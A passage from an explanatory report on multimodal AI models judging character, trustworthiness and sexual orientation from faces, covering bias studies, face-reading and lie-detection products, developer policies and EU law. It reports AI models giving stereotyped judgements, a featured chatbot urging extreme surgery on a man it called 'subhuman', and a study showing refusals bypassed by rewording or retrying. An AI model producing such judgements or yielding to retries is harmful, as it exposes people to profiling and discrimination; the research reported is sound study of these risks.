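| Claude Sonnet 4.5, competence | 89.0% | 92.5% | 96.0% | 78.5% |
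| Claude Sonnet 4.5, hiring and investing | 89.4% | 100% | 98.9% | 69.5% |

All four models did far better than the 50% expected from guessing. The three newer, more capable models were also less cautious than GPT-4o, basing their answers to hiring and investment questions on the face more often. Earlier research found that people also see the competent-looking faces as more masculine, so a preference for them could put women at a disadvantage even if the model never mentions sex.

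Two findings suggest that GPT-4o was not simply recalling ratings of these faces from its training data. When the researchers showed it each human face and asked where the face came from, it said that the faces were computer-generated but never identified the source. It also had more trouble telling similar faces apart, which would not happen if it had memorised a label for each picture. The researchers accept that neither finding rules out some exposure to the published faces.

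The monkeys were a further check, since GPT-4o is unlikely to have read about the characters of individual macaques. The researchers took photographs of five macaques that people had rated as nice and five rated as mean, paired each nice one with each mean one, and asked GPT-4o six times per pair which was more trustworthy. It chose the nice-looking monkey in 66% of the 150 trials. The paper reports this as highly significant, but the test treats every repetition as an independent observation. If the model nearly always gave the same answer to the same pair, there were effectively only 25 observations, from ten monkeys, and a 66% result could easily be luck.

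### Stronger than people, or only more consistent

In the competence experiment, GPT-4o chose the expected face 87.8% of the time. Lehr and colleagues estimate that people would do so about 62.7% of the time. No one had shown people these pairs, so the researchers calculated this estimate from ratings of single faces on a nine-point scale, using a standard formula for converting ratings into choices. They interpret the gap as a sign that the model may amplify human bias, and suggest this could be partly because its answers are more uniform.

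GPT-4o may have roughly the same preference as an ordinary crowd but express it without the disagreement between individuals, which could explain most of the difference between its choices and people's. If each of 25 people independently picked the expected face with a probability of 62.7%, the same for every pair, their majority vote would pick it about 90% of the time. A real crowd would probably pick it somewhat less often, because people often rated the most extreme "competent" faces below the more moderate ones.

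A second comparison has the same problem. The researchers had GPT-4o rate some of the faces on the nine-point scale, 50 times each. The degree of morphing explained 81% of the variance in its ratings but only 3.6% of the variance in people's ratings. Fifty ratings from one model are more like one person answering 50 times than 50 people answering once, so only the human figure includes differences in taste between people. The experiment does show that the bias wasn't caused by forcing a choice between two faces.

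Even if GPT-4o is only more consistent than people, employers who all use it may turn down the same applicants, as with photo-scoring software.

### How far the results carry over to real decisions

Most pairs of real people look much more alike than these faces did. If real faces follow a bell curve along the competence direction, with the same spread as the model faces, two people chosen at random will be at least 2 standard deviations apart about one time in six, at least 4 apart about one time in 200, and at least 6 apart about one time in 45,000. The column for the closest pairs is therefore the most relevant to a choice between applicants. In those pairs, GPT-4o's hiring and investment advice favoured the competent-looking face no more often than chance, but GPT-5 still favoured it 91% of the time.

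The models also had to choose between two strangers using only their looks, and the prompts included an instruction to rely on instinct if uncertain. GPT-5's 97% shows how it breaks a tie, but not how much weight it would give a face next to two CVs. An employer might still ask it to break such a tie between equally qualified people on a shortlist.

The crime results cover only questions that GPT-4o answered. The researchers tried a larger set and dropped those it refused, though they say they settled on the final three without looking at which faces it chose. The 68.7% therefore can't show how often GPT-4o would accuse a stranger of a crime if someone asked.

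Lehr works for Cangrade, a company that sells hiring assessments and could benefit if employers came to distrust general-purpose AI models. The team has published its data and the transcripts of its conversations with the models, so others can check the results.

Companies have since replaced the tested models with newer ones, which may be more or less biased. GPT-5 showed more consistent prejudice than GPT-4o, but among Google's smaller open models, a later version was less influenced by appearance than its predecessor.

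### The attractiveness halo

People tend to assume that attractive strangers have unrelated good qualities, such as intelligence, a tendency psychologists call the *halo effect*. AI models do this too, although some published figures overstate the effect.

*ChatGPT’s social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments by Robin Kramer of the University of Lincoln, who used photographs of real people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. Kramer showed ChatGPT 360 pairs of faces in which people had rated one face very high and the other very low on attractiveness, dominance or trustworthiness. ChatGPT agreed with the human ratings more than 85% of the time. When it rated 40 single faces instead of extreme pairs, its attractiveness ratings correlated at 0.52 with the average of 63 people's ratings and at about 0.36 with a typical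 individual's.

The evidence for a halo effect in that study is weaker. Dolan reports that in 92.5% of pairs, ChatGPT chose the more attractive face for at least one of three other qualities (intelligence, sociability and confidence). But tossing a coin for each quality would produce at least one such choice in 87.5% of pairs (1 − 0.5³). Showing a halo effect would require knowing how often ChatGPT chose the more attractive face for each quality separately.

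A better experiment compares two pictures of the same person. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) used portraits of 462 people and a second version of each made with a popular selfie app's beauty filter. Human raters found 96% of the people more attractive with the filter and none less attractive. Seven open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, then answered 91 either-or questions about every picture, such as whether the person was confident or insecure.

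Thirty-three of the questions contrasted a good trait with a bad one. The filter made a statistically significant difference to the answers for an average of 92.6% of these, according to the paper's results table (its abstract gives slightly higher percentages). In almost every case, the models judged the filtered version more favourably. The filter also strengthened gender bias in five of the seven models.

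These percentages measure how many questions showed a difference, not how large the difference was. With 462 pictures of each kind, a gap of about 0.17 standard deviations is enough to count as significant. The filter may also have smoothed people's skin and made them look younger or more made up, in which case the models could be reacting to youth or cosmetics. But the person, expression and clothes stayed the same, so it is hard to see how the filter could have revealed anything about anyone's honesty.

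### Changing only the face, or only the clothes

Editing software can now change one feature of a realistic photograph while keeping nearly everything else the same. This removes many of the confounds in the studies of criminals and dating-site users.

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started with 48 photographs of people at work, including doctors, cooks and chief executives. The researchers used an AI image editor to turn each person into ten versions, one male and one female for each of five racial groups, with the same clothes, pose and background. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared pairs of these versions. The researchers showed each pair twice, switching the positions the second time, and kept the answer only if the model chose the same picture both times. They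 discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.

The models usually chose the man when asked who earned more, but favoured the woman when asked whom they would feel more comfortable approaching. When Gemini compared any two of the ten groups on income, it chose the same group about 93% of the time on average, 43 percentage points above an even split. Black women tended to be judged the lower earners whichever group they were compared with. The results exclude inconsistent answers, so they somewhat overstate how decisive the models were.

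In the last part of the study, the team gave the models a job title, a short biography and one of the portraits, and asked them to recommend a salary. Changing only the face could change the recommendation. The models' earlier answers could be defended as a use of statistics, since men do earn more than women on average. Recommending a lower salary for a woman for that reason, however, helps to keep women's pay lower.

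The direction and size of these changes varied with the model and the job. The racial gaps were largest for chief executives and were smaller or reversed in other occupations, so an employer couldn't correct for them by adding a fixed amount to everyone in one group.

The controls also affect how biased a model appears. Gemini's salary guesses differed less between men and women, and between racial groups, on the edited photographs than on an older collection of ordinary ones. Part of what earlier studies called racial or gender bias may therefore have been a response to clothes and surroundings.

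Clothes and grooming were the subject of Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*. They generated 500 artificial people and about 50 variations of each, adding, for example, glasses, a tattoo or a business suit. Six open models chose between a favourable and an unfavourable description of every picture. If φ is the share of answers that were favourable, the effect of a change is

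Δ = φ(changed picture) − φ(original picture).

Averaged over all the changes, Δ was about 0.24 for "stylish" and 0.11 for "wealthy", but close to zero for "honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy". Worn-out clothes typically changed the answers by 0.17, and formal clothes by 0.12. Dressing up helped old people more than young people, with smart casual clothes adding 0.17 for the old and 0.08 for the young.

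The abstract's main claim is that about 15 cues account for nearly 80% of the total effect. But the final analysis covered only 34 cues, so 15 of them would account for 44% even if all were equally important. The study may also overstate the effect of clothes relative to hair or glasses, because the clothing pictures showed the whole body and the others showed only the head and shoulders.

The near-zero result for trustworthiness differs from that of Lehr and colleagues, whose morphed faces had a large effect on it. This may be because the two experiments changed different things, since a suit may suggest money without suggesting honesty. The form of the question could also matter. If a model calls nearly everyone trustworthy when it sees one person at a time, its answers will barely vary, but when it sees two people it has to choose the more trustworthy one.

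Newer models' judgements might change less. Kolli and colleagues found smaller changes in Google's Gemma 4 than in Gemma 3, by 42% for judgements of wealth and appearance and by up to 58% for personality. The models they compared also differed in size, so the newer version may not explain all of the reduction.

The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) asked five small models about 100 traits that no photograph shows, such as loyalty, phrasing each question in five ways. The models often gave different answers to "Is the person loyal?" and "Does the person look loyal?", although only the second is a question about appearance. All five models also scored at least 98 out of 100 for bias. These scores are less informative than they sound, because a trait counted as biased if any one of the five wordings produced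 a significant difference between groups. Five independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one significant result by chance 23% of the time, and with 5,010 photographs, even tiny differences would be significant.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

General models can also rate personality from video, as some hiring products do. *Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 of them on 1,104 fifteen-second clips of people talking. Each model rated the speaker from 1 to 5 on the Big Five traits, explained its ratings, and answered multiple-choice questions about events in the clip, such as when the speaker's expression changed.

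The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave the correct rating 64% of the time. GPT-5.5 was correct 56% of the time, only slightly more than the much older GPT-4o at 53%. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time, though always giving the most common rating would probably do better.

Kang and colleagues tested whether the models had detected any evidence for these ratings. They looked at the clips for which a model got at least three of the five traits right, and measured the share for which it got more than half of the questions about the clip wrong. They call this share the *prejudice rate*. It averaged 51% across the 27 models, and ranged from 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88% for GPT-4o mini. On average, a model got the ratings, the explanation and the questions right for only about 10% of clips.

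"Prejudice" is a strong word for this, because a model can react to a nervous laugh without being able to identify the second it happened, just as people often can't explain their first impressions. A model that is bad at the multiple-choice questions will also have a high prejudice rate, however it arrives at its ratings. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, the rate fell from 70% to 16% while accuracy on the questions rose from 32% to 66%, but the ratings hardly improved. So the later model is much better at finding events in a video, but that doesn't prove it bases its judgement of the speaker on them.

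A bigger problem is that the ratings treated as correct come from crowds of strangers who watched the clips, and nobody gave the speakers a personality test. Even a model with a perfect score and a prejudice rate of zero would only be predicting apparent personality.

### Copying an impression is not reading a character

None of these experiments compared a model's judgement with how the person in the picture behaves. Lehr and colleagues call the models' inferences incorrect on the basis of earlier research with human judges.

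A model that perfectly reproduced people's average impression of trustworthiness, and used nothing else, would be no more accurate than that impression. Going by the meta-analysis by Foo and colleagues, it would pick the more trustworthy of two people about 54 or 55 times in 100. GPT-4o's 97% for the most different faces measures how well it predicts people's opinions, not how well it identifies trustworthy people.

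A general-purpose model could in principle judge character better than the people whose words it learned from. Software trained on questionnaire scores finds some information about personality in selfies, and a general-purpose model may use the same cues, such as grooming or picture quality. Researchers could test this by showing the model standardised photographs of several hundred people whose behaviour is known, such as players in a trust game, and asking it whom to trust.

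Permission is one obstacle to testing commercial models. Gulati and colleagues left these models out partly because the terms of their photograph collections forbid uploading the faces to them. Kramer told Dolan that he realised only after finishing his research that uploading pictures to ChatGPT may count as sharing them with a third party. Researchers can avoid the problem by using artificial faces, but they can't use those faces to test accuracy.

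### GlanceFace

Some developers openly aim to predict impressions. In *Knowing You at First Glance*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present GlanceFace, a program meant to guide how a robot talks to someone it has just met. It combines a face-recognition network with an image encoder from Alibaba's Qwen models and assigns people to one of the 16 types of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular personality questionnaire based on four either-or choices, such as introversion or extraversion.

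The labels come from a website where users vote on other people's types, rather than from the photographed people's own answers to the questionnaire. The photographs come from large face collections that consist mostly of celebrities, so many of the voters had presumably seen these people act or give interviews and were not recording a first impression of a face.

GlanceFace picked the most popular type for 26% of 216 people it had not seen in training, compared with about 6% for a random guess among 16 types. But it combined all the pictures of each person, 184 on average, to do this. With a single picture, which is closer to what a robot would have at a first meeting, it picked the most popular type 19% of the time.

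Some types are also much more common than others. On the dimension called sensing or intuition, GlanceFace was right for 77% of people. The paper doesn't report how often a program would be right if it gave everyone the more common label, but a lower limit can be calculated from a rival program's scores. That program classified 163 of the 216 people correctly, with an F1 score of 85%. By the formula given earlier for lie detection, it must have correctly assigned 153 people to the more common side. Giving everyone that label would therefore have been right for at least those 153 people, or 71%, and possibly for more people than GlanceFace was.

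Chen, Zhu and colleagues say the program predicts how people seem rather than their real personality, and that nobody should use it for high-stakes decisions. The use they propose has low stakes but isn't harmless, because a robot that says less to people who look introverted could make the prediction come true.

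## Risks of selling multimodal models as judges of people

One team needed about 25,000 volunteers, a 75-item questionnaire and two neural networks to predict personality from selfies. Someone who wants to sell a similar report today needs only a paragraph of instructions and access to a general model that accepts pictures. An app sends the customer's photograph and the instructions to the model, which returns a page of text or a finished graphic.

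Carat's web page *Face Reading* includes a sample prompt, in Korean, for having OpenAI's GPT Image 2 place a portrait on a beige paper background and draw thin arrows from the forehead, nose and cheekbones to labels about career, wealth and authority. The prompt also requires every interpretation to be gentle, positive and just for fun, which fixes the tone of the reading before anyone uploads a face. WeShop AI, which offers a tutorial on making such reports, says they used to require a retoucher, a designer, a beauty consultant and a colour analyst, but does not list a psychologist.

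Sellers who prompt an existing model instead of training one also skip the testing that normally goes with training. They never have to compare the model's output with anything known about real people. Wu and Zhang's study of convicts was badly flawed, but they had to label their photographs and report an accuracy, which gave critics something to examine.

OpenAI does not check most apps in advance. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). Companies now need OpenAI's approval to resell direct access to its models, but not to use a model to power an app's features.

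### What the products promise

Several phone apps offer to read character from a single picture. App Store's *AI Face Reading*, the listing for Sima, promises to reveal "hidden personality traits" with "remarkable accuracy" from features such as the forehead and jawline. App Store's *PhysiognomyAI* invites people to upload a photo of themselves, a friend or a crush and "reveal what every face is hiding". BetaList's *FaceSage* describes an app that looks for "green and red flags" in a possible date and compares facial features with "calibrated faces". The comparison would be useful evidence only if someone had measured the character of the people with those faces.

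Other sellers claim much less. The seller of *Personality Detector Test*, on the App Store, says the app is for entertainment and doesn't really scan faces. cutout.pro says its *AI Face Reading* won't judge a customer's true personality. These disclaimers protect customers who read them but do little for a friend whose picture a customer uploaded.

Some business products claim to judge honesty. *PolygrAI Offers Real-Time Deceptions and Sentiment Analysis for Interviews* (Smith, 2025) describes a product that scores the risk of deception during interviews and meetings from voice, wording and body language. Trend Hunter's *PolygrAI Provides Real-Time Deception Risk Assessment & Analysis* lists recruiters, police, sales teams and insurers among its users. Another product, Revealense, analyses video for signs such as blinking, pulse and changes in skin colour. A reporter who tried it for ISRAEL21c's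 *An AI lie detector for today’s deepfake world* felt "surprisingly anxious" before answering a dozen questions about honesty, and anxiety in honest people has been a problem for lie detectors since the polygraph.

Not all of these companies disclose whether they use a general model, and some may have trained their own. Either way, the evidence for their products is thin. TTSReader's *PolygrAI*, a directory entry, lists that product's accuracy as "slightly above 70%" but doesn't specify who was lying, what they were lying about, or how anyone knew they were lying.

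### False accusations and shared mistakes

Suppose 5% of an insurer's claims are dishonest. Even if the tool correctly classifies 70% of the honest claims and 70% of the dishonest ones, 89% of the customers it flags will be innocent. The insurer can at least investigate further, but someone whose date has looked them up on FaceSage may never learn that there was a report.

Wrongful accusations from products built on general models are still mostly a prediction. The documented cases come from older methods, such as the American airport programme in which fewer than 1% of the passengers officers selected were arrested.

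If many buyers use the same model, its mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If they all rely on one model that gives the same answer every time, the chance is 30%. Suitable applicants face an average of three rejections in both cases, but with a shared model some are rejected by all ten employers and the others by none.

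Buyers may not notice the overlap, because products with different names can run on the same model. Different prompts and random variation in the answers would keep the overlap from being complete. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-5 nearly always preferred the same faces, and this consistency is what creates the risk. They didn't follow real applicants from one employer to the next, so the 30% remains a worst case.

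### Explanations that make a guess look reasoned

A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any verdict. In the McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, Jonathan Jarry describes giving a face-reading app a photograph of himself with a neutral expression. The app compared him to a bear. According to its report, his square jaw meant he commits for the long term, and his deep-set eyes guarded his emotions.

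Jarry then took another picture with the same clothes, background and lighting, but smiled. The app now called him a horse instead of a bear, changed his temperament from "choleric-melancholic" to "sanguine-phlegmatic", and described his eyes as "steady" and "focused". At least one of the reports was wrong, although both gave reasons that sounded specific. Jarry also uploaded a picture of the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, whom the app described as a bull and an "immovable anchor of authority". He wondered whether the military uniform had influenced the description.

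*Physiognomy*, an app on the App Store, advertises several methods that each give "a different way to read the same face". With enough methods, a customer will probably find a reading that seems to fit.

Unreliable explanations are well documented, both in Jarry's test and in the experiments where Llama cited vagueness as a sign of lying in statements that were mostly true. It is less certain that explanations make buyers trust a verdict more. Researchers could test this by showing employers the same score with and without a paragraph of reasons and comparing how often they act on it.

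### Changing a face to suit the score

Some software already encourages people to change their looks. In *OpenAI featured chatbot is pushing extreme surgeries to “subhuman” men*, White tested Looksmaxxing GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that rated men's attractiveness on a scale from online forums hostile to women. It classed one man as "subhuman" and recommended at least eight kinds of treatment, including jaw implants and an operation to break and reposition his jaw, at an estimated $50,000 to $200,000. It scored another man about 7 out of 10 and still suggested that he was one or two "upgrades" short.

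OpenAI had listed the chatbot sixth among its featured lifestyle tools, although the company says it reviews such tools before displaying them. White reports that OpenAI first refused to act on complaints, then removed the chatbot. The chatbot judged looks rather than character, but an app that reads dishonesty into people's jawlines could also make them want to change their faces.

White documents the advice, but not whether anyone had surgery because of it. A milder sign that people respond to such scores is an App Store review of Umax, an app that rates faces, in which one user says it turned them into "a facial fitness freak". People can also change how they behave. Tech Policy Press' *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* describes emotion monitoring that pushes students to be attentive or at least to "pretend". Once people perform for the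 camera, their scores partly measure how well they know which behavior scores well.

### Who bears the errors

If a smile changes the whole character report, a person with facial paralysis, or with the stiff face that Parkinson's disease often causes, may always get the unsmiling version. This is a prediction about these apps, since Jarry tested only his own face. But researchers have already found that emotion software misreads older people more often and rates Black basketball players as angrier than White ones with the same smile. General models also give different answers when only the sex or race of a face changes.

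The most serious predicted harm is the persecution of people labelled gay. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) note that 66 countries criminalise same-sex activity and that six UN member states can punish it with death. Officials there could use even an inaccurate tool as an excuse to detain someone, and a man wrongly labelled gay could find the label hard to disprove.

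Governments have used physiognomy this way before. Datta and colleagues recall that Nazi officials classified people by skull dimensions, nose shape and eye colour. More recent attempts have used cameras to find unwelcome people. Jarry describes a study, supported by the Slovak government, that trained software to recognise people begging in the street. That software was built for the task, and begging, unlike character, is visible on camera. With a general model, officials would not need to collect training examples.

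### What developers forbid

The large developers prohibit many of these uses. The rules differ in detail, as a comparison of OpenAI's policy with Anthropic's *Usage Policy* shows.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring people's trustworthiness | Forbidden "without notification or their consent" | Forbids classifying people by personal traits, social behaviour or biometric data |
| Inferring emotions | Forbidden except for medical or safety reasons | Forbidden at work and in education, with the same exceptions |
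| Inferring sexual orientation from biometric data | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Crime | Forbids making or suggesting decisions in law enforcement | Forbids predicting crime solely from personal traits or profiling |
| Hiring, credit and insurance | A qualified person must review the recommendation, and the applicant must know that AI was involved | No automation of high-stakes actions without human review |

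Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* forbids using biometrics without legally required consent. It also forbids automated decisions made without human supervision that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment. The consent rule gives little protection where the law doesn't require consent.

Anthropic's policy allows analysis that people have agreed to, including "consumer apps where a user has opted in". That seems to cover a user who uploads a selfie, but it shouldn't cover one who uploads a picture of a crush, because the crush hasn't opted in. The policy's wording on trustworthiness is also loose enough that a seller could argue that notifying people is sufficient.

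OpenAI's rule has no such exception for users who opt in. Read literally, it forbids character reports based on facial features, yet Carat and WeShop AI advertise face readings made with an OpenAI model. A seller might reply that a playful graphic doesn't evaluate anyone, but the policy doesn't specify whether playful uses are exempt.

Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reports that American law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's rules, which at the time included a ban on tracking someone's emotional state without consent. Anthropic reserves the right to make exceptions for certain government customers, and OpenAI for approved partners.

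A seller who dislikes one company's terms can also go to another. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found that they varied substantially in how strict and specific they were. If a model's weights are available for anyone to download, a seller can run it on its own computers, where the developer can't see what it is used for.

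### Refusing to classify, agreeing to draw

Developers also train models to decline certain requests. Datta and colleagues tested how far this protects people, using an image model from OpenAI and one from Google. Both models consistently declined when shown a single face and asked whether the person was gay or straight. They declined more than 90% of the time when asked which of two people was more likely to be gay.

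The researchers then asked the same models to edit 1,002 AI-generated portraits. They requested eight versions of each, one for each combination of four racial groups with "gay" or "straight". In a pilot, the models had sometimes added a romantic partner or a rainbow pin, so the instructions ruled out extra people, flags and symbols. Google's model refused 5 of the 8,016 requests. OpenAI's refused about 24% after up to five attempts, more often for "gay" than for "straight" and more often for Asian and Hispanic faces than for Black or White ones.

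OpenAI's model sometimes refused a request and then carried out an identical one, so its refusals are weak protection against anyone willing to try again. If a model refused at random three times in four, a user who asked five times would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.75⁵).

Datta and colleagues tested whether the "gay" and "straight" versions looked different, because a model could in principle comply harmlessly by making them look alike. Classifiers they trained to tell the two sets apart were right in 83% to 88% of cases, where chance is 50%. When both sets came from the same instruction, accuracy was 50% to 53%, so the difference came from the words "gay" and "straight". The result held when the researchers controlled for background, zoom and expression.

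The classifiers were working with generated faces, so they learned only how the two models draw a stereotype. The 83% to 88% therefore doesn't measure how well anything can recognise gay people. Skin and hair contributed most to the classifiers' decisions, though they also take up most of a portrait. Hair accounted for about half of the total in women and about a quarter in men, which fits an old stereotype about lesbians and short hair.

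The stereotypes then carried over into text. Datta and colleagues gave the edited pictures back to the models without saying how they had been made, and asked them to describe each person briefly as a character in a novel. Fashion and theatre came up more often for the "gay" pictures, and football for the "straight" ones.

Both models complied even more often with requests about crime. Each carried out more than 97% of requests to make someone look like a person with or without a criminal record, although the instructions ruled out mug shots and placards. Classifiers told the two kinds of picture apart in 71% to 87% of cases, but there were few test runs and the margins of error were wide.

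Datta and colleagues conclude that refusal can become a "fig leaf" over stereotypes that remain in the model. This is a fair criticism of relying on refusals alone. But refusing to say whether a real person is gay still prevents a worse harm than a clichéd drawing, and the study doesn't show that the edited pictures can be used to get around such a refusal. The researchers did think their pictures posed enough of a profiling risk to share them only with vetted users.

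*FairLens* (2026) proposes that, for hiring, legal and healthcare questions, a model should abstain when a face doesn't contain the evidence needed for an answer. This standard is more demanding than equal treatment, because a model that called 30% of every racial group dishonest would treat the groups equally but still have no basis for any of those judgments.

### If the software worked

Most of these objections would lose their force if the software were accurate, but the Leiden philosopher Alexandra Prégent argues that others would replace them. In the propositions attached to her dissertation, *Emotional privacy* (2026), she writes that the ethical risks of emotion recognition come mainly from its potential future accuracy rather than its present mistakes. Even a tool that judged people correctly would wrong them by exposing what they had chosen to keep to themselves.

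Universiteit Leiden's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) describes a scenario in which a hospital's system flags a surgeon as emotionally unstable on her way to the operating theatre. She is going through a divorce and worrying about a child, but insists she can do her job. She has to explain her private life to her employer to get back to work.

Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, imagines a system that reads emotions reliably, in real time, and adjusts for differences between individuals and cultures. Her premise is that people use expressions to do things as well as to show what they feel. A worried nurse stays calm to reassure a patient, and a teacher hides frustration to avoid discouraging a struggling pupil. Someone may also apologise sincerely while still irritated, because an apology commits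 them to behaving differently.

She argues that these acts work because nobody can directly see the feelings behind them. Observers have to interpret an expression in context and can change their minds about it, which she calls "epistemic friction". A trusted machine that displayed "irritation" during the apology would remove that friction, and the listener would attend to the machine's reading instead of the speaker's commitment. People could no longer take a stance, such as forgiveness, before they fully felt it.

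One objection is that customs would adapt, as they have to other technologies. Prégent replies that the new customs wouldn't serve the same purpose, because if an apology counts only when a detector confirms guilt, people can no longer use it to commit themselves despite mixed feelings. She seems right about apologies as they are being made, but people might learn to ignore the detector, much as they ignore a friend's blushing. Her argument depends on people treating the machine's reading as authoritative, which is more likely at work than among friends.

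Another objection is that exposing hidden feelings could protect people from manipulation or malice. She agrees, and allows that closer scrutiny may be justified in narrowly defined, high-stakes settings that already have rules and accountability, but she worries about extending it to ordinary life. Other critics doubt that such a machine could exist, given how much expressions vary. She answers that it would need only enough regularity across many signals to infer broad categories of feeling.

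The surgeon's case involves misjudgement as well as exposure. The system correctly detects that she is distressed, but the hospital wrongly concludes that she can't operate. Identifying someone's sexual orientation in a country that punishes it is a clearer example of harm from exposure, because a correct answer is enough to cause the harm.

Real tools would often do harm through both their correct and their incorrect judgments. A government acting on Kosinski and Wang's hypothetical list of 100 men would expose 47 gay men and falsely accuse 53 others. A more accurate program would falsely accuse fewer men but expose more.

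Prégent proposes as a remedy a right to emotional privacy, which the abstract of *Emotional privacy* defines as the ability to manage how emotionally legible we are to others. Under such a right, people could still choose to let a doctor, for instance, read their emotions.

### Uses worth protecting

Accessibility is the easiest case. Scientific American reports that AI glasses can read signs and menus to people with impaired vision and describe what is in front of them. A blind user may reasonably want to know whether the person opposite is smiling, which everyone else in the room can see. To tell them, the glasses only need to describe the face, not judge whether the person is happy or honest.

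Devices that interpret other people's feelings for the wearer are harder to judge. *The SCOPLE Wearable AI Device Determines Emotions and More* (Hemsworth, 2026) describes one that analyses the expressions and attention of people the wearer meets. Prégent accepts that such technology could help people who have difficulty recognising emotions. But the people being analysed haven't agreed to it, and the wearer might take a mistaken reading as fact. A device that reported only visible behaviour, such as "frowning, looking at the menu", would leave the interpretation to the wearer and would be wrong less often.

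Prégent mentions the early detection of neurological disorders as a medical use. A patient can consent to the test, and a doctor can check the result. The same recording would be much more dangerous if an insurer or employer had it.

Bias researchers need permission to ask questions that developers' policies discourage, because they have to ask a model whether it associates a certain jaw with crime to find out. Muir and colleagues found that developers' terms complicate research in psychology and computational social science. OpenAI's current policy, for example, allows model evaluation and benchmarking but forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and asking a model which of two faces looks more criminal could count as either. Anthropic exempts authorised security research and aggregated or anonymised analysis.

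## What the law forbids and allows

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general ban on software that judges people's character from their faces or voices. Their laws restrict particular uses, such as hiring and policing, and particular outputs, such as guesses about sexual orientation. The same program can therefore be illegal in a job interview and legal in a shop.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, goes furthest. It bans some practices and classes others as *high-risk*, which means companies may sell and use them if they meet requirements on things like accuracy, training data and human oversight. The main guide to the bans is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

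### Emotions at work and in education

The AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The original 2021 proposal did not include this ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

The ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, which under the Act includes faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm. It therefore doesn't cover software that infers an employee's mood from the wording of an email, or software that counts how often a newsreader smiles but doesn't infer that the newsreader is happy. Detecting a tired driver is also legal, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. But a company can't avoid the ban by saying its product detects an "angry attitude" instead of anger.

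The ban on emotion recognition at work covers recruitment and probation, so employers can't use it on applicants. A call centre may not track its employees' anger, but this ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers' anger. A university may use eye tracking to catch students cheating in an online exam, but not to measure their anxiety.

The European Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses require a certified medical device, and an employer can't monitor staff for stress, burnout or depression on health grounds. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer could monitor the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but couldn't then use the data to assess that person's work.

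The ban mentions only emotions, but under the guidelines it also covers intentions, and lie detectors are listed among the uses of emotion recognition. A tool said to detect an intention to deceive in an applicant's face is therefore probably illegal, but one said to detect a dishonest character from the shape of a jaw may fall outside the ban, because a lasting trait is neither an emotion nor an intention. If so, the ban covers pathognomy but not physiognomy in the strict sense, although the evidence for physiognomy is weaker.

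### Crime, sensitive traits and social scores

Another ban covers AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits and characteristics to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Police who scanned a crowd with a program like Wu and Zhang's, with no other grounds for suspicion, would very probably violate this ban. Adding a token second input wouldn't make the scan legal, since the European Commission says any other elements must be "real, substantial and meaningful". The ban doesn't apply when software supports a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime, such as a suspect's messages about buying weapons.

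Private companies are mostly outside this ban. It can apply to them when they work for the police or have a legal duty to look for particular crimes, as banks do with money laundering. It doesn't apply when a company assesses customers in the ordinary course of business to protect its own interests and any prediction of crime is incidental.

The Act also bans *biometric categorisation* systems that use people's biometric data to infer their race, sexual orientation, sex life, trade union membership, or political, religious or philosophical views. The ban covers commercial versions of the classifiers that Kosinski and his colleagues built. A system can be illegal even if it doesn't work, since one of the guidelines' examples is a system that "claims to be capable" of telling someone's religion from their face or tattoos. Developers may still label lawfully acquired pictures by these attributes,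 for example to check that a collection represents every ethnic group.

Clothes, accessories and social media activity don't count as biometric data. Programs can infer politics from shirt collars and sexual orientation from the brightness of a picture, but a seller whose software takes in whole portraits would probably fail if it argued that the software doesn't use the face. The guidelines treat it as illegal to analyse users' photographs for their assumed sexual orientation to target advertisements.

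The *social scoring* ban is the broadest. It covers systems that evaluate people "over a certain period of time" based on their social behaviour or on their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a setting unrelated to where the data came from. It covers scoring by both governments and companies. One example in the guidelines is a city that rates residents' trustworthiness from things like late library books, then withdraws benefits from those with low scores.

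### Is a trustworthiness score legal?

No provision of the AI Act mentions rating a person's trustworthiness from their face, so the answer depends on who does it and why.

| AI Act rule | Does it cover a trustworthiness score from a face? |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | Only if the score depends on an inferred emotion or intention |
| Ban on predicting crime from a profile | Only if the score predicts crime, and rarely for private companies |
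| Ban on biometric categorisation | No, because trustworthiness isn't on the list |
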